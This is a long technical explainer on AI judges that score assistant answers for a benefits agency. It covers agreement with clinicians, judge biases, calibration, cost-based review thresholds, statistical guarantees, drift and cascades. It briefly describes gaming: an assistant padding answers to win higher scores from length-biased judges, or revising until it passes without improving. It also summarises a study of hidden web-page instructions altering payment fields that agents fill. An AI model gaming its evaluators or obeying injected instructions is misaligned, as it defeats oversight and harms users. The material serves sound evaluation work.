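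A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, met this standard on four of the 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient than the clinicians on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was harsher on eight.

Even equivalence gives little assurance for a review loop, because the test compares average scores. A judge that rated half the responses one point too high and the other half one point too low would pass. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, measures agreement on individual responses. It averaged 0.22 between an AI judge and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two AI judges.

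The judges failed most clearly on demographic bias. Nearly all of them gave every response a perfect score on this criterion, while the clinicians saw problems in some. Such scores are completely consistent, but they can't help anyone find a biased answer. If the clinicians were right, this was a judge error, since the rubric included the criterion. The benefits agency could have the same problem if it added a similar criterion.

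GPT-5 scored responses more harshly when they were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, while MedGemma, a medical model, scored them more leniently. An agency that answers in several languages would need reference labels in each.

These judges are models from 2025, and the researchers did not try improving the prompt, for example by adding Rwandan clinical guidelines. Other medical studies have found much closer agreement. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a judge scoring clinical summaries reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human evaluators, where 1 is perfect. Summaries are probably easier to judge because most of the relevant facts are in the source text. Williams and colleagues note that OpenAI reported human-level judging on all 34 criteria it examined in HealthBench, which uses specific yes-or-no criteria instead of general five-point ratings.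 If the specific criteria explain the closer agreement, the agency can rely on a judge more for "states that applications close on 31 March" than for "understands the applicant's circumstances".

Judges also differ in which mistake they make more often. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested how well four judges found human rights violations in model responses. Three missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Adding examples to the prompt changed how strict the judges were but did not always improve their agreement with human labels.

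Some of an AI judge's apparent strictness may come from the rubric. In the comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings than people did on six of seven datasets with graded criteria. The human raters may have followed conventions that the rubric left out, such as forgiving small mistakes in a learner's essay. A better judge could not apply these conventions unless someone added them to the rubric.

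### Constant verdicts, changing reasons

Rerunning a judge is an easy way to test it, but this can miss mistakes that the judge repeats. In *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), four models judged 320 texts, each of them 90 times. The texts were performance reviews and career statements of the kind a human resources department might produce with AI. On average, more than 99% of verdicts on a given criterion were the same across runs.

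The justifications varied far more. Shergadwala used a program to extract the main evidence from each justification, such as a number or a quotation, and calculated how often the most common version appeared. It appeared in 99% of runs when the criterion required a specific phrase, but in only 19% when the criterion set a 200-word limit. A judge might report 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the text both times.

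The verdict could still be right, since both counts are below the limit. The study measured consistency, not accuracy, and some variation in reasons is harmless. When judges decided whether a career statement was action-oriented, the most common justification appeared in 35% of runs, partly because they cited different words from the same text. But a false word count can mislead a reviewer who treats it as evidence. Shergadwala recommends using code to check word counts, formats and exact phrases, and using the model only for questions of meaning.

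Shergadwala prefers to measure consistency with a statistic called Gwet's AC1. On one criterion, repeated runs agreed 99.8% of the time and AC1 was 0.996, but a version of kappa was only 0.52 because nearly all the verdicts were the same. AC1 is therefore suitable for comparing repeated runs, but it would be a poor measure of agreement with the agency's reference labels, because the judge that passes all 10,000 answers would have an AC1 of about 0.95.

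### Position, length, style and self-preference

Features that should not affect the verdict can also influence judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested this with pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They changed one detail, such as the order or the tone, and counted how many verdicts changed. They subtracted the changes that occurred when they sent the same prompt twice. They tested eight decision models and seven language models (five from 2026).

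All eight decision models changed some verdicts when the two answers swapped places, while the 2026 language models hardly did. Other recent models are less consistent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that reversing the order changed 14.7% of verdicts from MiniMax-M2.7 and 32% from Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. Scoring one answer at a time avoids this problem, but the order in which the prompt lists the possible verdicts can still affect the result.

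Length affects the scoring of single answers too. In the Rwandan study, each additional standard deviation of length multiplied the odds of a higher rating from clinicians by 1.20. Longer responses may have been slightly better, so the clinicians' figure is a useful baseline. The figure was also 1.20 for GPT-5, but it was 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore length. An assistant could therefore get higher scores from some judges by padding its answers, without becoming more useful.

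Emotional tone had the largest effect in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone reduced a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The answers in each pair were equally correct and differed mainly in clarity, so the original choice may have been easy to change. Several decision models also favoured answers described in the prompt as preferred by most people or written by a famous model. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several.

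Self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour answers from its own model family, seems smaller in recent measurements. In the Rwandan study, Gemini's odds of giving a higher rating were 1.66 times as high for answers from its own family, and GPT-5's were 1.23 times as high. Clinicians favoured answers written by other clinicians more strongly, with odds 2.65 times as high. These ratios may partly reflect real differences in quality. Meguimtsop and colleagues largely avoided that problem by having two judges assess the same responses. In responses from OpenAI's models, GPT-5.5 counted refusals of misconduct only 0.98 percentage points more often than Claude Opus 4.7 did.

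Common remedies for judge errors bring modest improvements. On students' chemistry answers, Rao and Callison-Burch raised a judge's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% by including five graded examples in the prompt. This corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. On the synthetic chatbot conversations, Autorubric's default measures, which include graded examples and shuffling the order of possible verdicts, raised exact agreement by 3.1 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of judge mattered much more, since Gemini reached 60.4% and Llama 19.4% with the same measures. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

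Combining several judges into a jury has only limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. The best jury in the Rwandan study matched the clinicians on five criteria instead of four, although the researchers had chosen its weights to fit the clinicians' scores. Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's most confident wrong verdicts. The language models repeated Jev's answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

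### What a stated 90% confidence means

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among 1,000 verdicts with 90% confidence, 900 should be correct. Calibration matters most when a loop uses confidence to decide which verdicts to escalate. If the loop accepts all 1,000 verdicts and only 760 are correct, it accepts 240 wrong verdicts instead of the expected 100.

Researchers often summarise the gap as the expected calibration error. They group verdicts by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences in proportion to the size of the groups:

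expected calibration error = sum over groups of (nₖ ÷ N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of verdicts in group k and N is the total. Suppose the agency's judge gives 8,000 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 91% are correct, and 2,000 with 70% confidence, of which 60% are correct. The error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.052.

Language models can be considerably overconfident. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge compared 490 pairs of answers and estimated the probability that the first was better. The first answer was better in 76% of the pairs where the judge's estimates averaged 88%, but in only 46% of those where they averaged 69%. In the second group, the judge would have done slightly better by choosing the other answer.

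How the judge's confidence is measured also matters. The same study compared the probabilities the judge stated with token probabilities, the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its verdict as it writes them. The average gap across groups was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Most of the token probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

Decision models seem to do better. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev's probabilities were calibrated on the two datasets with yes-or-no criteria. However, Lukassen and colleagues found that well-calibrated decision models were still biased. Probabilities that are calibrated on ordinary answers may become unreliable when the tone or some other irrelevant feature changes.

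If a judge states 88% confidence but is right only 76% of the time, a team with enough reference labels can recalibrate it by lowering the 88% to 76%. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists several standard methods, including temperature scaling, which uses a single factor to make all the probabilities less extreme. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), earlier studies of judges' confidence had not tested whether an adjustment fitted on one task works on another. An agency that recalibrates its judge on questions about rent should therefore check it again on questions about disability benefits.

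A perfectly calibrated judge is not necessarily useful. On an ordinary day, 95% of the agency's answers are sound, so a judge that passes every answer with 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But it gives the 500 defective answers the same confidence as the sound ones, so no confidence threshold can separate them.

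## Setting the threshold

The benefits agency passes any answer that scores at least 0.85, but it has not justified that figure. To do so, it needs to compare the cost of reviewing an answer with the cost of releasing it unread. Suppose a review costs r = €5 in staff time, and a defective answer that reaches the public costs m = €200 on average, including appeals, corrected payments and harm to the person who asked. Let p be the probability that an answer is defective and h the share of defects that reviewers catch.

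expected cost of releasing = p × m

expected cost of reviewing = r + p × (1 − h) × m

The last term covers defects that reviewers miss. Reviewing is cheaper when r is less than p × h × m, which gives the rule:

review when p > r ÷ (h × m)

If reviewers catch every defect, the cut-off is 5 ÷ 200, or 2.5%. If they catch only 60%, it rises to 5 ÷ 120, or about 4.2%. When reviewers miss more defects, fewer outputs are worth reviewing, because each review prevents less harm.

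The same costs can be used to calculate what the judge is worth. Without a judge, every answer has the same 5% probability of being defective, which is above either cut-off, so the agency would have to review all 10,000 answers at a cost of €50,000 a day. Releasing them all unread would cost €100,000 a day. With the judge, the daily cost falls to €26,750 if the agency reviews only the 1,350 flagged answers and reviewers catch every defect among them. That total is €6,750 for reviews and €20,000 for the 100 defective answers the judge passes.

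The €200 is the least certain of these numbers. If the true figure is between €100 and €400, the cut-off is between 5% and 1.25%, and the agency should check whether its decisions change within that range. Reviews also delay answers, so the agency should add the cost of that delay to r.

### From a score to a probability

The cost rule requires the probability of a defect, which a rubric score does not give. A score of 0.90 does not mean the answer has a 10% chance of being defective.

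The agency also can't use the judge's confidence unadjusted, because judges can be overconfident. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the judge's token probabilities for the first answer averaged 98% in one group of pairs, but that answer was better in only 61% of them. If the agency took the 98% at face value, it would estimate the risk at 2%, just below its cut-off of 2.5%, when the real risk was 39%.

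The agency can instead ask people to label a random sample of scored answers, including some that the judge passed. It then calculates how often answers with a given score are defective. Suppose this gives the following results, scaled up to a full day:

| Judge's score | Answers | Defective | Probability of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| 0.60 to 0.84 | 850 | 100 | 12% |
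| 0.85 to 0.94 | 2,000 | 70 | 3.5% |
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 6,650 | 30 | 0.45% |

Reviewing the 2,000 answers that score between 0.85 and 0.94 would cost €10,000. If reviewers catch every defect, this would prevent €14,000 of harm, so the agency should raise its pass mark from 0.85 to 0.95. If they catch only 60% of defects, it would prevent only €8,400 of harm, so the agency should keep the pass mark at 0.85.

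This table is an example of histogram binning, one of three methods that *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes for turning a reported confidence into a probability. Histogram binning sorts cases into groups and gives every case the rate observed in its group. Isotonic regression also produces steps, but never lets them go in the wrong direction. If answers scoring 0.90 turned out to be defective more often than answers scoring 0.88, it would merge the two groups and give both their joint rate. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with only two adjustable numbers, a and b:

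calibrated probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × L + b)), where L = ln(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here c is the judge's confidence. With a = 1 and b = 0, the confidence stays the same. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a confidence of 98% becomes 87.5%.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compares such methods on the combined scores of several AI judges and recommends Platt scaling when labels are scarce. Isotonic regression overfitted when the scores took only a few distinct values. This could affect the agency, since a rubric with ten equally weighted yes-or-no criteria has only 11 possible scores.

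Each judge and each criterion may need its own adjustment. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three AI judges scored diagnoses more strictly than a panel of experts did. The researchers used 330 expert evaluations to fit a separate isotonic regression for each judge on each of four scores, including patient safety. This removed the average difference from the experts, as the method is designed to do. It also narrowed the spread of scores, because it raised them all while the maximum stayed at 5.

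Chance also affects the estimated probabilities. If the agency labels 100 answers that score between 0.85 and 0.94, it should expect three or four defects, but it could easily find one or six. It would release such answers unread if it found one defect, and review them all if it found six.

### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to limit the influence of chance on the choice of threshold. Their judges compare two answers and predict which one people would prefer. They turn each judge into a "selective evaluator", which returns a verdict only if its confidence is at least λ and otherwise abstains. The user chooses α, the share of returned verdicts that may disagree with people, and δ, the acceptable risk that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee fail:

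P(judge agrees with people, given confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ

To find λ, the researchers use a calibration set, which consists of cases that people have already labelled. Suppose that at some threshold the judge returns n verdicts on this set and k are wrong. The observed error rate, k ÷ n, is a point estimate and may be too low by luck. The researchers therefore calculate an upper bound, the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with so few errors:

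upper bound = the largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

The calculation is simplest when there are no errors. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time gets 58 verdicts in a row right with a probability of 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1%, and 59 in a row with a probability of 4.8%. So 59 accepted cases without an error are needed to claim an error rate under 5% with 95% confidence. If there is one error, the same claim requires 93 cases. Claiming an error rate under 1% with the same confidence requires 299 cases without an error.

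The agency's cut-off of 2.5% requires a sample of 119 answers with no defects. Only 0.45% of answers that score 0.95 or more are defective, but a random sample of 119 of them would still be free of defects only about 58% of the time. An agency that wants to allow for one defect needs a sample of 188.

Testing many thresholds also raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. Jung and colleagues start with the strictest threshold, such as 0.999, and lower it step by step. They stop as soon as the upper bound exceeds α and use the last threshold that passed. This threshold can be too lenient only if the first one with a true error rate above α passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The method therefore needs no further correction for the number of thresholds.

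However, the strictest threshold accepts the fewest cases, so it may fail for lack of data. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the strictest threshold failed and ended the search, although more lenient ones would have passed. In most of the paper's runs, no threshold met a 5% target on ordinary cases. With 60 to 350 accepted cases, the observed error rate had to be below about 2% or 3% to pass.

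Jung and colleagues tested their method on TL;DR, a collection of summaries that people had compared. They set a target of 90% agreement with δ = 0.1 and ran the test 1,000 times, each with a different random calibration set of 500 cases. Their full method, which passes uncertain cases from cheaper judges to stronger ones, met the target in 90.8% of runs and returned verdicts on 55.7% of cases. They also tried GPT-4-turbo with a point estimate, using the most lenient threshold that met the target on the calibration set. This covered slightly more cases (57.7%) but met the target in only 47.5% of runs. A threshold that only just meets the target on one sample will miss it on new cases about half the time. On chatbot conversations, the full method met an 85% target in 91.0% of runs, and GPT-4-turbo with a point estimate met it in 54.4%.

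The judges in these tests were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, which were current in 2024 but are now far behind the best models. The statistical argument is the same for any judge, but a better one should be able to return more verdicts at the same target.

A judge can return more verdicts when its confidence better separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Jung and colleagues improved this separation by asking each judge the same question five times, with different examples of human preferences each time, and averaging the results. On TL;DR, this cut GPT-4-turbo's expected calibration error from 0.196 to 0.039. On the chatbot conversations, the full method with five calls per judge cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4-turbo verdict on every case. With one call per judge, the method cost about a third less than GPT-4-turbo alone and still met its target in 90.3% of runs, although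 coverage fell from 63.2% to 60.9%.

### Applying the guarantee to released answers

According to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), existing guarantees for AI judges cover only comparisons between two answers. The binomial calculation works for any verdict that is either right or wrong, so the agency could apply it to single answers. But if the agency set a 90% target for raw agreement, the judge that passes everything would meet it without ever abstaining, because its raw agreement is 95%. The agency should instead limit the share of defective answers among those it releases.

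Even then, the guarantee covers the average defect rate, while the cost rule applies to each answer. With a pass mark of 0.85, about 1.2% of released answers are defective, which is below 2.5%. But the released answers include 2,000 with a 3.5% risk, which the agency should review if its reviewers catch every defect. The agency has to test a group of answers separately to find out whether it can release that group unread.

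A weaker guarantee needs fewer labels. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) keeps a running total over the accepted cases in the calibration set. Each correct verdict subtracts α and each wrong one adds 1 − α, and a threshold is acceptable if the total is −1 or lower. For a 5% target, 20 correct verdicts with no errors are enough, compared with 59 under the binomial bound at 95% confidence. But the target holds only on average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn, so the error rate may exceed 5% with the one set the agency has.

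In tests with a 10% error target, SCOPE's average error was between 9.7% and 9.9%. On one benchmark, a judge based on Llama-3.1-70B accepted 54% of cases under SCOPE, compared with 17% under the method from *Trust or Escalate*. The older method was at a disadvantage because Badshah and colleagues gave it a confidence measure with only three values. SCOPE kept the average error within the target with as few as 50 labels, and coverage hardly improved with more than 200 to 500.

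Random mistakes in the labels made SCOPE stricter. When the researchers reversed 10% of the calibration labels, the Llama judge's coverage on that benchmark fell from 55% to 2%, while its error stayed below the target. Mistakes that all labellers share are more dangerous because they can make bad answers look sound. No guarantee covers a property that the labellers' rubric omits.

### When no threshold can meet the target

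SCOPE is related to conformal risk control, a family of methods that use labelled cases to choose a threshold that keeps the expected loss within a limit. These methods don't require the judge to be accurate or calibrated. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal risk control to decide whether to release, withhold or escalate an output.

The guarantee limits the share of all outputs that are both released and defective. For the agency, this is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%, close to the 1.2% of released answers that are defective. But if the agency released only 2,000 answers and 100 were defective, the share of all outputs would still be 1%, while 5% of released answers would be defective. A team that relies on such a guarantee therefore has to check whether it limits the defective share of all outputs or only of released ones.

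Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that some targets force a system to withhold many outputs. If a share μ of all outputs is bad and at most a share α of released outputs may be bad, then:

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

With μ = 5% and α = 1%, the agency must withhold at least about 4% of its answers. Even a perfect judge would have to withhold 404 answers, all of them defective, which would leave 96 defective answers among the 9,596 released. The agency's real judge flags 1,350 answers, and the defect rate among the rest is still above 1%.

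Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence measure and target, on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. The simplest statistical bound certified 51 and the most efficient certified 80. In the main run, none of the certified combinations exceeded its target on new data.

Many of the failures had little to do with the choice of bound. On one set of factual questions, the models were wrong 80% of the time, so they would have had to withhold at least 78% of their answers to meet a 10% target. On a structured data extraction task, where errors averaged 3%, certification usually succeeded. Guarantees are therefore hardest to obtain where error rates are highest. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones made fewer errors, so current frontier models would probably meet more of these targets. Kotte advises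 teams to estimate μ from a labelled sample before they try to certify anything.

### Separate thresholds for separate kinds of answer

A defect costs €200 on average, but the cost varies widely. If a defective answer to someone facing eviction costs €5,000, the cut-off for such answers is 5 ÷ 5,000, or 0.1%. If a clumsy but correct sentence costs €10, the cut-off is 50%. The agency therefore needs a different threshold for each kind of defect.

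A single threshold can also hide a high failure rate in one group of answers. Suppose 200 of the 8,650 released answers concern eviction, and 40 of the 100 false accepts are among them. A fifth of the eviction answers are then defective, but the defect rate across all released answers is still 1.2%.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in AI agents that send emails and make payments. Hidden instructions on a web page can change what an agent enters in a field, which matters much more for a recipient's account number than for the body of an email. About 12% of the fields determined where an action goes. If all failures occurred in those fields, an overall failure limit of 1% would allow about 8% of them to fail (1% ÷ 0.12). In one test with an overall limit of 10%, the overall failure rate was only 2.9%, but the system let through every attacked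 field of this kind.

With separate thresholds and a limit of 1%, failures in these fields stayed at or below 0.3% on all six models, while one of the single-threshold alternatives allowed up to 21.2%. But separate thresholds preserved only 9% to 15% of the agents' legitimate work, compared with 23% to 43% for that alternative. The detector in this comparison also had access to text from the attacker's goal, which a real system would not have.

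Rare kinds of content may have too few labels to set their own thresholds. In Rahman and colleagues' method, n labelled cases can support a limit no lower than 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a 1% limit requires at least 99. Fields for passwords and other credentials had at most 22 labelled cases, and the researchers pooled them with other high-risk fields. To claim a defect rate under 0.1% with 95% confidence using the binomial bound, the agency would have to label 2,995 eviction answers and find no defects. At 200 eviction answers a day, collecting them would take 15 days. Reviewing every eviction answer is more realistic.

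More thresholds also mean more guarantees that can fail. With ten independent guarantees, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 40%. Raising each to 99.5% confidence reduces this to about 5%, but showing that an error rate is below 5% then takes 104 error-free cases instead of 59.

### Drift and changed judges

These guarantees assume that the labelled cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties. This assumption can fail when the questions change, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a change in benefit rules doubles the share of defective answers to 10%, while the judge's two rates stay the same. The judge now passes 200 defective answers and 8,100 sound ones. The chance that a passed answer is defective has risen from 1.2% to 2.4%, almost the agency's cut-off.

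In tests, such changes often broke the guarantee. When Badshah and colleagues chose a threshold on an easy benchmark and applied it to harder ones, the error reached 20%, against a target of 10%. Kotte simulated gradual change by calibrating on earlier items in a dataset and testing on later ones. Fixed thresholds missed their targets in 15 of 25 cases, and in 14 of 16 when the calibration and test data came from different datasets.

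Milder changes may do no damage. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one set of chatbots and tested them on answers from others, but still met the target in more than 90% of runs. Robustness can also depend on which model produces the scores. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that scoring methods that seemed robust to a change of data with one model performed worse with another.

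Replacing the assistant can have the same effect even if users ask the same questions. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this "transport failure". If the new assistant writes longer answers and the judge favours length, an answer that scores 0.95 might have a much higher risk than the 0.45% in the agency's table.

Changing the judge or its prompt changes the scores. Under the procedure in *ConformalGuard* (2026), a method for filtering emails, the team then freezes the new version, collects and scores a fresh calibration set, and recalculates the threshold before putting the system into service. The order matters because the guarantee requires the scoring method to be fixed before calibration. If the agency adjusted its judge's prompt until the judge did well on the calibration labels, those labels would no longer be a fair test.

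The fresh set also has to be large enough. Saeed and colleagues updated a small model, then used 160 new cases for each kind of data to set new thresholds with a target error rate of 10%. On ordinary cases, the error rate among accepted answers was 11.6%. On financial news, the model accepted only 1.2% of cases and got 40% of those wrong.

Monitoring can show that recalibration is needed, but the obvious signals may miss some changes. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of cases in which some correct answers became much more common than others while the individual cases looked the same as before. Monitors that tracked the model's confidence detected at most 1% of these changes. A test that compared the mix of the model's answers with the usual one detected 95% to 99%, typically after about 36 cases. Detection would be harder for the agency, because even if defects doubled, a window of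 50 would contain only about two more flagged answers.

An alarm does not restore the guarantee. When Saeed and colleagues switched to a stricter threshold after an alarm, one of their models still exceeded the 10% limit in 84% of streams from a general-knowledge test, down from 100% without the switch.

Kotte did find a method that kept within the target in all 16 transfers between datasets. It continually updates its evidence and withholds any output for which that evidence is insufficient, but it needs the correct result for every case, including those it withholds. Kotte proves that no method that releases anything can guarantee the target under arbitrary change if it receives results only for released outputs. The agency has the opposite gap, because its reviewers read only the answers it holds back. It also needs labels for released answers to keep its threshold up to date.

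## Routing outputs to stronger judges, people or revision

With a pass mark of 0.85, the benefits agency holds back 1,350 answers a day. So far it has sent all of them to reviewers, but it could also send answers to a stronger judge or back for revision. Some answers with good scores may also need a check.

| Destination | When it is suitable | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The risk of a defect is low enough to accept | Nobody checks the answer before the user reads it |
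| Revision | The judge has found a fault that the assistant can fix | The new version may have new faults |
| Stronger judge | The first judge is unsure | The second judge may make the same mistake |
| Human reviewer | The stakes are high, or the judges lack the necessary knowledge | Reviewers have limited time and also make mistakes |
| Refusal | No available check makes the answer safe enough | The user has to ask elsewhere |

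Whether revision makes sense depends on which criteria the answer failed. If the answer lacks only the application deadline, the assistant can add the date and the judge can score the new version. Revision is riskier when the assistant doesn't have the missing fact, since it may invent one. The agency should also limit the number of attempts, because an assistant that keeps revising may eventually get a passing score without improving the answer.

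Low confidence in a verdict is a reason to ask another judge before revising the answer. The verdict may be wrong, and revising a sound answer could make it worse.

Disagreement between judges is another reason to doubt a verdict. If two judges give opposite verdicts on a yes-or-no criterion, one of them must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially between judges that share training data, prompts or criteria, according to *JABER* (2026). If a second judge also passes 80 of the agency's 100 false accepts, comparing verdicts exposes only the other 20.

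The stakes are often clear from the question alone, so the agency can send every answer about eviction to a reviewer. It should also consider whether it could undo a mistake. If the assistant asks for an unnecessary document, the agency can send a correction the next day. If the assistant gives a deadline that is a week too late, the correction may arrive after the real deadline. Reviewers therefore need to check deadlines before release but can check document lists afterward.

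### A cheap judge backed by a stronger one

*JEV-as-a-Judge* tests routing by confidence alone. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had Jev, one of the decision models described earlier, judge every case first. If its confidence reached a threshold, its verdict stood. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that cost 277 times as much per judgment, judged the case without seeing Jev's verdict, and its verdict was final. The researchers call this a cascade.

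In the main test, the judges compared pairs of answers in which one answer was labelled as better. Jev judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. They used 96 labelled pairs to choose a threshold of 0.9, then applied it unchanged to 1,610 other pairs. Later they ran the cascade live on 570 pairs from two new sources, which they chose because Jev does badly on that kind of material. They used a new threshold for each source.

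| Pairs | Escalated | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Cascade's cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences (1,340) | 24.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 26.7% |
| Hard questions (270) | 64.8% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 66.8% |
| **Main test (1,610)** | 31.5% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41.4% |
| New source: knowledge, maths, code and instructions (400) | 67.8% | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 69.3% |
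| New source: hard questions answered by another model (170) | 89.4% | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 91.0% |
| **Both new sources (570)** | 74.2% | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 75.5% |

In the main test, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, a difference of about 15 pairs. That gain can only come from pairs that Jev judged confidently and correctly and GPT-6 would have got wrong. GPT-6 re-judged the escalated pairs, which included 85% of Jev's errors. But five-sixths of the pairs were ordinary preferences, on which Jev was already as good as GPT-6. GPT-5.6 Sol was also 1.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 across the study's public benchmarks, at half the price.

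On the new sources, the cascade matched GPT-6 exactly but saved only a quarter of the cost, because the cheap judge's confidence was too low on 74% of the pairs and they had to be escalated.

Jev did well when it could find the verdict in the text, but badly when it had to reason its way to one. It was within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality and on whether evidence supports an answer, but 13 points behind on code, 14 on maths and 28 on logic puzzles. In the benefits example, Jev could probably check whether an answer gives the deadline, but working out whether a man's irregular wages put him below the income limit is more likely to need the stronger judge.

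### Choosing the threshold with 100 labels

For each of the new sources, the researchers chose a threshold using 100 labelled pairs that both judges had assessed. They were willing to lose up to two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone. For each possible threshold, they gave a pair +1 if only the cascade was right, −1 if only GPT-6 was right, and 0 otherwise. They accepted the threshold if:

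d − 1.645 × s ÷ √n ≥ −0.02

Here d is the average of these numbers, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of pairs. The second term allows for an unlucky sample. At a threshold of 0.9, the cascade did exactly two points worse than GPT-6 on the labelled pairs from the first new source. A rule based on the average alone would have accepted this, but the formula gives −4.3 points, so the researchers used 0.95 instead.

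The researchers also simulated the choice of threshold many times. With the simple rule, the cascade lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of runs, and extra labels did not help. With the formula and 96 labels, this happened in about 5% of runs. When they set separate thresholds for ordinary preferences and hard questions, it happened in 0.6% of runs. All the simulated samples came from the same collection of pairs, so the results are probably optimistic for a workload that changes.

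A mixed sample can hide a problem in one part of the workload. When the researchers paired Jev with GPT-5.6 Sol, the simple rule gave a threshold of 0.7. The cascade then did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ordinary preferences but lost 4.8 points on hard questions, which made up only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs. If the agency's 100 labels included only five answers about disability benefits, it could miss a similar loss on those answers.

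The formula is also less strict than the guarantee in *Trust or Escalate*. A threshold with no losses or gains in 100 pairs passes, but the true loss could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence.

### Confident mistakes

A cascade cannot correct a mistake if the first judge is confident in it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* found two situations in which this happened often.

Jev was less accurate when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. The researchers tested this with 500 prompts that had right and wrong answers in several styles. When both answers had the same style, Jev chose the right one 85.4% of the time. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, this fell to 76.6%, while GPT-6 fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. On these misleading pairs, Jev was also wrong in 7.9% of the verdicts it gave with at least 90% confidence, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate. A cascade with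 a threshold of 0.9 scored a full point lower than GPT-6 on the misleading pairs. Raising the threshold to 0.99 closed this gap but meant escalating 76% of them.

The other situation was judging prose without a reference text. Jev and GPT-5.4 checked 200 general responses for invented claims and agreed with human labels 53.5% and 56.0% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Yet their average confidence was 91% and 96%. Jev's confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, and no threshold can help in that case. When the judges had the source document for a summary, both agreed with the labels about 70% of the time. The texts differed too, so the document may not explain the whole improvement. The agency should at least give every judge the current benefit rules.

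### When the second judge repeats the error

Rao and Callison-Burch are more sceptical about cascades. Higher-priced language models repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident errors, only slightly less than the 96.0% reported earlier for cheaper models from the same companies.

The researchers also used the recorded verdicts to simulate cascades on nine datasets, with Jev first and an inexpensive language model second. When they chose thresholds on separate data, the cascade was less accurate than the best single judge on six of the nine. The largest gain was only 2.7 points, even with a threshold chosen on the test data itself. Cascades were better at saving money. On seven datasets, a cascade matched the best language model at less than half its cost. A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, also gained little from a backup, partly because it was already the best judge on most datasets.

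These findings conflict less with the Carnegie Mellon study than they seem to. There, Jev gave 2,332 verdicts with 100% confidence, and GPT-6 and Jev were both right or both wrong on all but two. They shared about 50 errors, though some of these may be faulty labels. Escalating these verdicts would have achieved almost nothing. The cascade worked because GPT-6 corrected many of the errors Jev made with less confidence. On the hard questions, it corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors.

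Those questions had answers that a stronger model could work out. Most of the datasets used by Rao and Callison-Burch contain graded ratings, which may depend on the unwritten conventions mentioned earlier. They also didn't test a flagship model such as GPT-6 as the second judge. Before an agency pays for a stronger judge, it should check on its own labelled cases whether that judge corrects the first one's errors. It needs people to catch the errors that both judges make with confidence.

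### Reviewers' errors

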